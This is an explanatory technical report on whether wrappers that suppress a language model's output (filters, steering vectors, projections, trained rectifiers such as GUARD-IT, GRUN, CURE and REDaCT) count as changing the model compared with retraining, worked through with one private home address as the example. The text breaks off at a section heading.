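# Does a wrapper that suppresses behavior count as having changed the model?

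## Models, weights and the systems built around them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers learned in training and stored in a file. A developer who wants the program to stop producing something, such as a private person's home address, can try to alter the weights. The developer can also add a wrapper, which is any component that changes what users receive without changing the stored weights, such as a filter that blocks certain replies.

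Privacy laws can require a company to delete personal data. Companies make commitments about what their models will not do, and auditors sign statements about models that other people rely on. In each case, adding a wrapper may or may not be enough to meet the obligation or support the statement. To judge, readers need a rough idea of what is inside a model and what only surrounds it.

### Weights, activations and the next word

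Language models are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes a neural network as layers of small processing units, or neurons, joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is called a weight.

Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 3 and 2 over connections with weights 0.5 and −1. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results (3 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −0.5), applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The numbers passed between neurons are called activations, and they are temporary values the model computes while it processes one input. A new prompt produces new activations from the same weights. When the reply is finished, the activations are gone and the weights file is unchanged.

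Training sets the weights. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It does this across billions or trillions of examples. After that the weights stay fixed, and the model does not go on learning while people use it, as Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*.

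When someone types "The home address of" followed by a name, the software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through the network's layers, and the network then gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, where z_i is the score of token i. A separate rule then picks one token, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the calculation again.

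Lin insists on distinguishing the probabilities from the particular text that comes out. If the rule for picking text involves chance, an address missing from one reply can appear in the next without any change to the model.

If the address "14 Elm Street" was in the training text, training may have left the weights in a state where "14" is likely to follow the person's name, "Elm" is likely to follow "14", and so on. The weights file doesn't contain the address as a line of text, and the tendency to produce it is spread over weights that also affect other outputs. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) contrast this with a database, where a clerk can find and delete an entry. They know of no clean way to find and delete a single training example in a model's weights.

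### The model and the deployed system

Few people use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The deployed system is the model and everything around it that shapes what a user receives.

The boundary between a model and a system is contested. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent definition of either term. They define a model as the trained parameters, or weights, plus the architecture, which specifies how those parameters combine to turn an input into an output. They define a system as one or more models plus an interface,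 the configuration that connects them, and any additional components.

Sun and colleagues then sort the parts of a typical chatbot. They count the weights as part of the model, but not the activations, which are temporary results of a calculation. They also exclude the system prompt, a standing instruction that the software silently adds to each conversation, and any filter that follows hand-written rules. If the filter is a small neural network with its own parameters, they mark it as a "maybe". They do count an adapter, a small trained add-on that attaches to a frozen model, because the two produce a single result together and the adapter has no use alone.

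Some wrappers closely resemble adapters. A developer who adds one can truthfully report that the original weights file is unchanged, even though the model has gained a part under this definition. From here on, "weights" always means the original file, to keep the question of whether that file has changed separate from the argument about the word "model".

Developers commonly train a finished model further on examples of good and bad answers so that it refuses certain requests. This ordinary safety training rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it produces a different file. People often mistake it for a wrapper, and Lin lists the idea that it adds a removable filter to a neutral core as one of six misconceptions.

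In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever a reply was about to contain certain people's names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behavior to a hard-coded filter between the model and the user. One of the names belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. This wrapper changed what people got from ChatGPT, but the same names caused no trouble in OpenAI's interface for programmers.

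In closed serving, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers. Users send text and get text back through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software do the sending. The provider decides which wrappers to use. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights as a file that anyone can download. People who run the file on their own machines get the model without the developer's wrappers, unless they install them.

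### Why developers reach for wrappers

Cost is the main obstacle to retraining a model without the unwanted data. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. They estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often call retraining without the unwanted data the "gold standard", but that it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Many thousands of people might also ask for deletion, and each request would in principle require retraining the model again.

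A filter for one address takes a few lines of code and can go live within a day. More elaborate wrappers still take little time to prepare. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, built one that alters activations whenever a question touches on forbidden material, and preparing it took between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on a single chip. Their models had 0.8 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind the leading chatbots, so the times aren't directly comparable with a frontier training run. Still, preparation time would have to increase enormously with model size to go from minutes to the months such a run takes. Their method also lets a developer inspect, update or withdraw each request separately. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the forgotten content "stays in the parameters".

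Besides being expensive, retraining requires the developer to find the data first. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes a July 2025 discussion between technical researchers and data protection regulators, organized by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. People write the same address in many ways, and a developer would have to catch every version. The researchers considered saving up requests for the next scheduled retraining, but doubted this would work well, partly because companies may increasingly update an existing model instead of training a new one. Editing the weights directly is cheaper, but information in a model is so tangled that removing one topic can damage others. The researchers agreed that most developers were using filters, and that neither retraining nor weight editing was yet routine for this purpose.

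A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, and reaches that model only through an API, doesn't have the weights and so can't retrain them. To suppress a behavior, it has to add a filter or ask its supplier for help.

### Four developers and one address

The rest of this report uses one example, in which a private person discovers that a chatbot gives their home address to anyone who asks, and complains.

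Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, asked Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, for personal details of 28 public figures and told it not to search the internet. It returned a consistent home address 54% of the time and a precise birthday every time. A consistent answer can still be wrong, however. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) warns that a model asked for an email address will nearly always write something that looks like one, whether or not the address exists.

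*On the Privacy of LLMs* counted only email addresses that also appear in the training data. Given 5,000 blank email headers, the older model GPT-J-6B still produced 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data, averaged over three runs.

An address can also reach the user without coming from the weights. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that reporters at the news site Futurism gave the chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and got correct, current home addresses for ten. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, points out that the screenshots show at least some of this information credited to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. If a system looks up an address, retraining its model would not stop the leak.

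The running example therefore needs some assumptions. The address is real, it was in the training data, and the chatbot recites it from the weights with web search switched off. Four developers offer services built on identical copies of the same model, and each responds to the complaint differently:

- The filtering developer installs an output filter, which checks every reply and blocks any that contains the address.
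- The steering developer adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at run time, which pushes the model toward refusing.
- The rectifying developer trains a rectifier, a small module that attaches to the unchanged model and corrects its activations or its outputs. The corrector in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) detects leaks in a reply and rewrites it, for example, while *REDaCT* (2026) uses a learned vector to redirect a model's written reasoning at the first leak.
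- The retraining developer finds every copy of the address in the training data, deletes them all, and trains a new model from scratch.

Ask any of the four services for the address now, in plain words, and it declines.

It is not obvious which of the four companies may tell the person who complained "We have deleted your address" and which may make only the weaker statement, "Our service will not give out your address." Even the developer that retrained its model has to be careful. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model retrained without a particular phone number can still generate it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like.

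A regulator will want to know whether the company has met a legal duty to erase, or kept a promise about what its model can do. A developer that has corrected its model's behavior could point to newly trained parameters elsewhere in its service, or to the model's unchanged weights file. Both descriptions are accurate, so the regulator has to decide which one is relevant to the duty or promise.

The auditor may have the hardest job, because someone who can only type ordinary questions into the four services will see four refusals and may be unable to tell which company retrained its model. The developer that used a filter asks the auditor to certify that "the model does not disclose the address", and the auditor must decide whether to sign.

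## How filters, steering vectors, representation edits and rectifiers work

The four services in the example give the same refusal, but their developers intervene at different points in the calculation. The model turns a prompt into activations, the activations into scores for the next token, and the scores into a reply. A wrapper can act at any of these points. To act only when the address comes up, it must be able to recognize the address, so it often has to store something about the information it suppresses.

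### Filters

The filtering developer's program searches each finished reply for "14 Elm Street" and replaces any reply that contains it with a fixed message. By then the model has already written the address. The program's list has to contain the address or a coded version of it, and if someone deletes that entry, the next person who asks gets the address.

An exact search for the address misses "fourteen Elm St." and a conversation that gives the street in one reply and the number in the next. An input filter checks the question instead of the reply and can refuse before the model runs, which saves computation. But it may miss "How do I walk from the station to her house?", which doesn't look much like a request for an address.

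Learned filters compare the meanings of texts instead of matching strings. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, built one for developers who keep receiving deletion requests. It uses an embedding model, a network that turns texts into vectors (lists of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The developer embeds every item in the forget set, groups nearby items into clusters, and has a language model write one plain-English refusal rule for each cluster. The system keeps the rules and the center of each cluster, and the developer can delete the original data. Pan and Wang state that nobody can recover the raw samples from what remains. This claim is harder to accept for a rule protecting one person's address than for a rule about hazardous chemistry, because the address rule would presumably still have to name the person.

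When a question x arrives, the system embeds it and measures its average distance from the k nearest cluster centers:

d(x) = (1/k) × the sum of (1 − cos(x, c)) over those k centers c

The cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If d(x) is above a threshold τ, the model answers as usual. If not, a language model checks whether the question matches any of the rules for the nearest clusters. This check can run as a separate filter, or the software can put the rules in the system prompt and have the model write both a verdict and an ordinary answer in one pass. If the verdict is a match, the software replaces the answer with a refusal, so the forbidden answer may exist briefly on the provider's computer.

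Raising τ sends more questions to the check, so the system misses fewer hazardous questions but wrongly refuses more ordinary ones. Pan and Wang measured both kinds of error on two sets of multiple-choice questions: WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge and should get normal answers. With Llama-3-8B and the distance gate alone, the system refused 98.8% of the biology questions but also 5.0% of MMLU. Adding the rule check cut wrongful refusals to 3.1%, but refusals of the biology questions fell to 96.8%, which raised the number missed from about 15 to about 41 out of 1,273. With the rules but no gate, the system wrongly refused 27.4% of MMLU.

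The rule check also makes the system less sensitive to the choice of threshold τ. As Pan and Wang raised τ from 0.20 to 0.45, wrongful refusals rose sharply with the gate alone but stayed fairly flat with the full system.

They also used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors that appears in most of the experiments below. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Since the authors don't exist, the researchers know the model learned its answers from this training, and they can train a second model on only the remaining authors to see how a model that never learned about the others responds. With Llama-3-8B, the filter refused 92.5% to 97.5% of questions about the forgotten authors, depending on what share was to be forgotten, and 0.6% to 7.5% of questions about the rest. Rewording the questions barely changed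 the refusal rate for the forgotten authors.

None of this changes the weights. The developer can undo a request by deleting its rules, and the model then answers those questions as it did before.

### Steering vectors

The steering developer intervenes earlier, while the model is still computing. At each layer the model holds a running list of numbers for each token, which the next layer takes as its input. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model the list has 4,096 entries. Call it h. Steering replaces it with

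h' = h + αv

where v is a fixed list of the same length and α is a number that sets the strength. The later layers then carry on from h' as if the earlier layers had produced it.

To find v, the developer collects two sets of prompts, for example requests that the model refuses and similar requests that it answers. The developer runs both sets through the model, records h at one layer, and averages h over each set. The steering vector is the first average minus the second. If the two sets are well matched, differences in topic and wording mostly cancel out, leaving the direction that separates refusing from answering. This works only to the extent that the model represents refusal as a direction, an assumption researchers call the linear representation hypothesis.

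Suppose each activation is a list of two numbers instead of 4,096, and the activations average (3, 1) for refused prompts and (1, 2) for answered prompts. Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, −1). If a new question produces h = (1, 1) and α is 0.5, the steered activation is h + αv = (2, 0.5), which is closer to the average for refused prompts than h was.

The developer has to store only v, α and the layer number. A general refusal vector contains nothing about Elm Street, which is good for privacy, but this also means it pushes the model toward refusing requests for recipes and train times. When Turani and colleagues removed the gate from their own method and applied a single vector to every input, the usefulness score of a 1-billion-weight model fell to 0.00. A 3-billion-weight model lost 0.10 to 0.16 on a combined score for forgetting and usefulness.

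They identify two further problems with the standard recipe. A single vector computed from varied material averages away conflicting directions, and adding anything to h changes the length of h, which can disrupt later layers.

Switching steering off means setting α to zero, and the next reply comes from the original calculation.

### Deleting or rotating a direction

Instead of adding a fixed amount, a developer can delete whatever lies along one direction. Let r be a list of length 1 pointing in that direction. The edit is

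h' = (I − rrᵀ)h

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and rrᵀh is the part of h that points along r. With r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the amount along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2r leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no part along r. If an activation already has no part along r, this edit leaves it unchanged, whereas steering would shift it.

After this edit, two activations that differed only along r are identical. But the model may hold related information in other directions or at other token positions, and later layers may be able to rebuild what the edit removed. The developer stores only r and the choice of layers, and undoes the edit by not applying it. Since the edit is a fixed matrix multiplication, a developer could also fold it into the weights, which would produce a different file.

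Turani and colleagues' method, GUARD-IT, combines a projection of this kind with steering and adds a gate. To prepare it, they embed the documents in the forget set, sort them into clusters, and run each cluster through the target model. For each cluster, they store its center and its average activation at one layer, about a quarter of the way up the model. They also store the average activation for material the model should keep. They keep all these vectors outside the model's weights.

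When a question comes in, the gate compares its embedding with the cluster centers. On the Llama models, a cluster becomes active if the cosine is at least 0.55. If no cluster is active, the question runs through the unmodified model. Otherwise the software averages the stored activations of the active clusters into one list p, and subtracts whatever p shares with the average for retained material:

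v = p − ((p · m) / ‖m‖²) m

where m is the average for retained material. This is the projection from above, applied to the steering vector instead of to the activation. It is meant to keep the edit from damaging things the model should still be able to do.

The software then rescales v to a typical activation length, subtracts a fraction α of it from h, and rescales the result to h's original length. For example, if h is (3, 4), with length 5, and the software subtracts (3, 0), the remainder is (0, 4), which it rescales to (0, 5), changing the activation's direction but not its length. Turani and colleagues set α to 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the model.

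GUARD-IT was compared with 16 other methods on TOFU, 12 that edit weights and 4 that act at run time. Each method had to make Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights forget 1% or 5% of TOFU's fictional authors. In all six combinations, GUARD-IT kept usefulness within 0.01 of the original model, kept fluency above 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scored at least 0.53 out of 1 for forgetting. No other method met all three marks in every combination.

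That result is about consistency, and several competitors did better in particular cases. On the 5% task with the 8-billion-weight model, a weight-editing method called UNDIAL beat GUARD-IT by 0.64 to 0.58 on the combined score, with slightly more fluent text. But on the 1% task with the 3-billion-weight model, UNDIAL scored only 0.08 for forgetting, compared with 0.66 for GUARD-IT. A developer who can test each request before release might reasonably choose UNDIAL, while one who has to handle requests automatically would probably prefer GUARD-IT because it never fails badly.

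Turani and colleagues also ran a control that kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse, added to the prompt. The forgetting score dropped from 0.68 to 0.13 on the 1% task. This score depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which the instruction left largely unchanged. An output filter wouldn't improve the score either, however well it worked, because it acts after the model has computed its probabilities. So the score measures something narrower than whether users can get the address.

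The researchers then tested whether GUARD-IT resembles a model never trained on the forgotten authors. They used a statistical test that compares how two models rate correct and incorrect answers. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between them. On the 1% task, GUARD-IT's p-value was 0.77 with the smallest model and 0.92 with the middle one. On the 5% task, it was 0.0014 with the smallest model, a clear failure. Turani and colleagues point out that forgetting more authors is harder and that five times as many questions make the test more sensitive. The good result on the 1% task may therefore partly reflect the lower sensitivity of a test with only 40 questions.

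The gate has the same trade-off as a filter. It fired on 86% of questions about forgotten authors, so roughly one in seven went through the unmodified model. It also fired on 1% of unrelated inputs.

Outside TOFU, GUARD-IT lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Over ten consecutive deletion requests on TOFU, GUARD-IT's scores stayed constant to two decimal places, while half of the competing runs had fallen to zero by the end.

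Turani and colleagues re-cluster all the forget documents collected so far whenever they add a request. The procedure, as described, therefore requires the developer to keep the documents that people have asked it to forget. The vector store is derived from those documents, and Turani and colleagues warn that it needs its own protection. If the developer removes the store, the original behavior returns.

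An edit can also act on a model's internal features, which some developers publish instead of its answers so that others can build on them. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) present a method for frozen image models that estimates where the features of the remaining classes lie and moves the features of each forgotten class on top of them, so that a new classifier rarely recognizes the forgotten class. One version needs no samples from the remaining classes, and another uses summary statistics that the developer stored for every class before the deletion. Cai and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could still recognize a class from the features of a model retrained without it, and more easily when the model was more accurate.

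### Rectifiers

Everything in GUARD-IT comes from averages and geometry, and no part of it goes through training. The rectifying developer trains a module instead.

Ren, Dai and colleagues, in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, built such a module, called GRUN. It changes an activation according to

h' = h + g(h) φ(h)

The gate g is a small trained function whose output lies between 0 and 1. It should be close to 1 when the prompt concerns the forget set and close to 0 otherwise. The correction is

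φ(h) = Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R projects h onto a few directions, four in these experiments. W and b give the target values for h along those directions. The module uses Rᵀ to add the difference between the target and current values to h, leaving everything outside the four directions unchanged. Ren and colleagues apply this to the last token of the prompt at three of the model's later layers. During training, they show the module labeled examples from the forget set and from retained material so that the gate can learn to tell them apart.

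For the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the module is about 0.001% of the model's size. In one TOFU test, training it took 0.02 GPU-hours, compared with 3.19 for updating all the weights with the same forgetting objective. In another test, with a different objective, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers about forgotten authors was 0.20 after updating all the weights and 0.02 with GRUN. GRUN also kept more of the model's usefulness, scoring 0.89, compared with 0.75 for updating all the weights and 0.94 for the original model.

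Turani and colleagues got much worse results with GRUN than Ren and colleagues, who developed it. They report that a Llama model of the same size stayed fluent but no longer forgot, scoring 0.09 or less on forgetting. Neither team's figures are conclusive, because the two used different scores and Turani and colleagues, who were testing a rival to their own method, may have tuned GRUN poorly. Ren and colleagues themselves write that GRUN does not achieve true unlearning.

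Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, place their module in an image classifier, just before the final layer, which predicts the class. The module is a trained map f that turns the activation z into f(z). Training minimizes the sum of two penalties, with the second weighted by 0.001. The first grows when f moves the activations of retained images. The second grows with the distance between the activations of forgotten images and those of the dataset as a whole, so f learns to bring the forgotten images' activations closer to the rest.

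The map works well for whole categories. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, the map made the classifier forget five classes. Accuracy on those classes fell from 71.2% to 0.2%, while accuracy on the rest fell only from 73.8% to 73.4%. On a larger dataset, training the map was 233 times faster than retraining the classifier.

The evidence is weaker for forgetting scattered examples, which is closer to the case of one person's address. Almudévar and Ortega had the classifier forget a random 10% of its training images and then ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given image was in the training data. On CIFAR-100, the attack was right 70.5% of the time before the map was applied and 70.9% after, compared with 68.7% for a retrained classifier. On a simpler dataset, its accuracy went from 58.0% to 57.7%, compared with 54.2% after retraining.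 The map closed more than half of the gap to retraining only on the largest dataset. The activations that enter the map still encode the forgotten images. The experiments did not include language models.

Other modules revise text the model has already drafted. An early example is *Aligner* (2024), a separate model that takes a question and a draft answer and writes a corrected version, keeping more of the draft when it is good. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time, and the model drafts the next sentence from the corrected text.

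CURE, the corrector in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, applies the idea to forgetting. The model writes a draft, and a program searches a stored list of forbidden facts for those most similar to the question and draft. The software then attaches a small trained adapter to the model. With the adapter attached, the model compares the draft with those facts and produces one score for "leak" and another for "no leak". If the difference between the scores, converted to a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold, the model and adapter rewrite the draft. Afterwards, the software removes the adapter, and the original weights remain unchanged.

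The adapter has 14 million parameters, and in the TOFU test answering took 1.32 times as long as before. On indirect questions, which describe a forgotten author without giving the name, CURE cut leaks by 69.2%. A weight-editing method cut them by 6.7% and an input-based guardrail by 11.2%. A developer can add a fact to the list without further training, but the list has to contain the fact, so in the running example the rectifying developer would keep the address on file to suppress it.

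With CURE, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 62.45% to 0.08%, even though the system still chose one of the offered answers 97% of the time. Random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. A system needs information about which answer is correct to be wrong almost every time.

*REDaCT* deals with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning for leaks, using the question and up to two earlier sentences as context. At the first leak, the software cuts the text off, appends a trained list of numbers in place of ordinary words, and lets the model continue from there, usually to a polite statement that it doesn't know. The software repeats this for later leaks, up to a set limit.

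On TOFU-style questions no final answer leaked, and usefulness stayed within 0.016 of the original model's. As with the filters, the results depended on the classifier's threshold. At 0.5 the system caught every leak in the smallest test. Lower settings flagged harmless sentences and reduced usefulness, and settings above 0.9 missed a large share of the leaks. In the largest test the classifier flagged at least one sentence for each of the 400 forbidden questions, so the underlying model was still starting to give the information away every time. The provider would have to withhold the reasoning until the check was complete.

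A developer can also correct the model's scores for the next token before the software picks one. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses two small models that start out identical. The developer trains one to forget and leaves the other unchanged. At each step, the software subtracts the unchanged model's scores from the trained model's scores and adds the difference to the large model's scores.

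Suppose the large model gives "14" a score of 5 and "Sorry" a score of 3. Considering only these two tokens, the formula from the previous section gives "14" a probability of 88%. The untouched small model gives both tokens a score of 2, and the trained one gives "14" a score of −1 and "Sorry" a score of 3. Adding the differences, −3 and +1, to the large model's scores changes them to 2 and 4, and the probability of "14" falls to 12%.

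*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) uses only one small model, which the developer trains to memorize the forget set and forget everything else. The software subtracts the small model's scores from the large model's. Where both models score "14" highly, its score drops sharply. On other topics, the small model's scores are nearly even, so subtracting them changes little. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) says this approach produces fewer garbled outputs. It is awkward for a person who wants their address deleted, though, because the developer trains a new model to memorize that address.

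These methods don't change the large model's weights, but they need access to its scores. The offset method also needs small models that divide text into the same tokens as the large one, as *SoK* (2025) points out. A company that receives only finished text can't use either method.

### Methods that sound like wrappers but change the weights

You can't reliably tell from a method's name whether it leaves the model's weights fixed. In *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) update one of the model's weight matrices to redirect activations toward regions where the model responds that it cannot answer, though "activation redirection" sounds like steering. The method in *Erase at the Core* (2026), which is presented as representation unlearning, attaches extra modules to an image model and trains the model itself along with them.

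The word "rectifier" is no more reliable. In *EditSR* (2026), a system that finds equations to fit data, the Rectifier is a second trained module that edits the equation a first network drafted, much as a corrector edits a draft reply. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses "rectification" for a procedure based on rank-one editing, which alters a weight matrix. An auditor told that a developer has "rectified" a model therefore still has to ask which numbers changed and where they are stored.

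The techniques in the table all leave the original weights file as it was.

| Technique | Where it acts | What it stores | Does it depend on the input? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list output filter | Finished reply | The blocked text or a coded version | Yes, it blocks only matching replies | Delete the entry |
| ICCU | Question, before the user gets an answer | Written rules and cluster centers | Yes, through a distance threshold and a rule check | Delete the rules for that request |
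| Plain steering vector | Activations at a chosen layer | One vector, its strength and its layer | No, it adds the same vector every time | Set the strength to zero |
| Projection | Activations at chosen layers | One direction | The direction is fixed, but the amount removed varies | Stop applying it |
| GUARD-IT | Activations at one early layer | Cluster centers and average activations | Yes, through a similarity gate | Delete the stored vectors |
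| GRUN | Last prompt token at three later layers | A trained gate and correction | Yes, through a trained gate | Detach the module |
| Representation Unlearning | Activations just before an image classifier's final layer | A trained map | The map is fixed, but it moves forgotten images most | Remove the map |
| CURE | Draft reply | A trained adapter and the forbidden facts | Yes, it rewrites only drafts that it flags | Delete the fact or detach the adapter |
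| REDaCT | Written reasoning and answer | A trained classifier and a corrective list of numbers | Yes, it acts only on sentences that it flags | Detach both parts |
| Score shifting | Scores for the next token | One or two small models | Yes, the correction varies with the text | Stop adding the correction |

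## Three meanings of "changing the model"

With their original files intact, the filtering, steering and rectifying developers can all say that they haven't changed the model. They can also say that they have, since the person who complained now gets a refusal where there used to be an address. "Changing the model" can mean at least three things, each with its own test:

- The weights have changed if the stored file is different. To find out, compare the old file with the new one, number by number.
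- The behavior has changed if a particular system responds differently to a particular set of inputs. Replies vary by chance, so the test compares probabilities. If even one of the inputs now makes some reply more or less likely than before, the behavior has changed.
- The disposition has changed if the model would act differently even with the wrapper gone. To find out, take the wrapper off, ask for the address in many ways, and compare the results with those from the original model.

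By these tests, the three developers who used wrappers have changed only the behavior, while the one who retrained the model has changed the weights, the behavior and the disposition.

Applying the behavior test requires specifying which system is meant. The filter that cut off ChatGPT's replies at certain names changed the behavior of the website but not of OpenAI's API. The result also depends on where the system ends. The filtering developer has changed the system's behavior if it ends at the text the user receives, but not if it ends at the model's scores for the next token. The steering developer has changed the behavior even in that second case.

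### Folding a wrapper into the weights

The weight test seems the most objective of the three, and it is the easiest to run if you have both weight files. But for some wrappers, the result depends on how the developer chooses to save the work.

Many of the steps inside a model have the form

h = Wx + b

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a grid of weights (a matrix), and b is a list of constants called the bias. The file stores both W and b. The steering developer adds αv to the result at run time, which gives

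h' = (Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with the same W and a new bias, b + αv. The developer can save the new bias in the file, delete the steering code, and get the same activations for every input.

Deleting a direction r works in a similar way:

h' = (I − rrᵀ)(Wx + b) = (I − rrᵀ)W x + (I − rrᵀ)b

Here the developer replaces W with (I − rrᵀ)W and b with (I − rrᵀ)b.

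Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, the rows of W are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and b = (0, 1). For the input x = (1, 2), Wx is (2, 3) and h is (2, 4). Steering with v = (2, −1) and α = 0.5 adds (1, −0.5), so h' = (3, 3.5). If the developer instead changes the bias to (1, 0.5) and runs the layer without steering, the result is the same, (2, 3) + (1, 0.5) = (3, 3.5).

If we delete the direction r = (0.6, 0.8) instead, the part of h along r at run time is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, and subtracting 4.4r leaves (−0.64, 0.48). In the folded version, the new matrix has rows (0.8, −0.48) and (−0.6, 0.36), and the new bias is (−0.48, 0.36). Multiplying the new matrix by x gives (−0.16, 0.12), and adding the new bias gives (−0.64, 0.48), the same as the run-time result.

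Users couldn't tell the folded versions from the run-time ones, but someone who has the file and knows αv can subtract it from the new bias and recover the original layer. Folding in the projection, however, removes part of what the layer held. The second row of the new matrix is −0.75 times the first, and the same is true of the bias, so nobody can recover the original W from the new file alone.

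Researchers have published edits of this kind both as wrappers and as changes to the weights. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for making Llama models more truthful. It identifies the attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, whose activations best separate true answers from false ones. In the experiments, a wrapper pushed those activations in the "true" direction while the model wrote. On Alpaca, a Llama model tuned to follow instructions, this raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. The adjustments add up to one constant vector per layer, regardless of how many heads are adjusted, so they can be written into the model's bias, and the paper gives a formula for doing this. Li and colleagues also released a stand-alone Llama 2 model with the edit built into its weights.

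*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, covers a broader family of edits. It gives the smallest edit that prevents any linear classifier from predicting a chosen concept from the activation better than a constant guess would. A linear classifier scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries. An edit achieves this exactly when it makes the average activation the same whether or not the concept is present. The LEACE edit has the form Ph + d, where P is a fixed matrix and d is a fixed vector, so it can also be folded into the weights by replacing W with PW and b with Pb + d. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a model by erasing a concept's direction is a special case of this edit, for activations that average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction.

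The guarantee is narrower than the word "erasure" suggests. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a yes-or-no concept, the edit removes at most one direction, and some linear scores can still carry information about how examples rank. The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear.

### Where folding fails

Folding works only if the edit applies the same matrix and offset to every input. A layer of the form Wx + b turns evenly spaced inputs into evenly spaced outputs. Suppose a gate leaves activations of 0 and 1 alone but adds 5 to an activation of 2. The outputs are 0, 1 and 7, which are not evenly spaced, so no choice of W and b can produce them. Gated methods such as GUARD-IT and GRUN therefore can't be folded. A fixed rotation is a matrix and folds easily, but GUARD-IT's rotation depends on the activation it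 rotates, so it couldn't be folded even without the gate.

Depth causes a different problem. Each layer of a language model reads a running list of numbers and adds its result to that list, so several components have contributed by the time a projection acts. Suppose a token's list starts as (2, 1) and the first layer adds (1, 3), for a total of (3, 4). Deleting the first coordinate at run time leaves (0, 4). If the developer edits only the first layer's weights, that layer adds (0, 3) and the total is (2, 4), so the first coordinate is still 2 instead of 0.

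To match a projection applied throughout the model, the developer has to edit every component that writes to the running list. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) calls the run-time and weight versions "mathematically identical in effect" when every such component is edited. For a model that divides some of its work among many sub-networks, called experts, this meant editing each expert separately. A steering vector is easier to build into the weights because a constant added to one bias stays in the total.

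A developer who can't fold a gate into the model's existing weights can still save the gate's parameters in the same file as the model and supply new code that uses them. This makes the file longer but leaves all the original numbers in it.

A developer can also use the packaging trick in reverse, to make any change to the weights look like a wrapper. Suppose the retraining developer's new model has the same architecture as the old one. The developer could subtract the old weights from the new ones, store the differences in a second file, and have the software add them to the old weights whenever the model loads. Users would get the retrained model, but the original file would be unchanged. So a regulator who hears that "the weights are intact" may learn only how the developer organized its files.

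The test also has faults in the other direction. Rounding every weight to fewer decimal places changes almost the whole file, but the model might still recite the address.

These are strong objections to using the weight test as a general definition of change. The test is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether a file that someone might copy, publish or steal is the old one.

### Masks and finks

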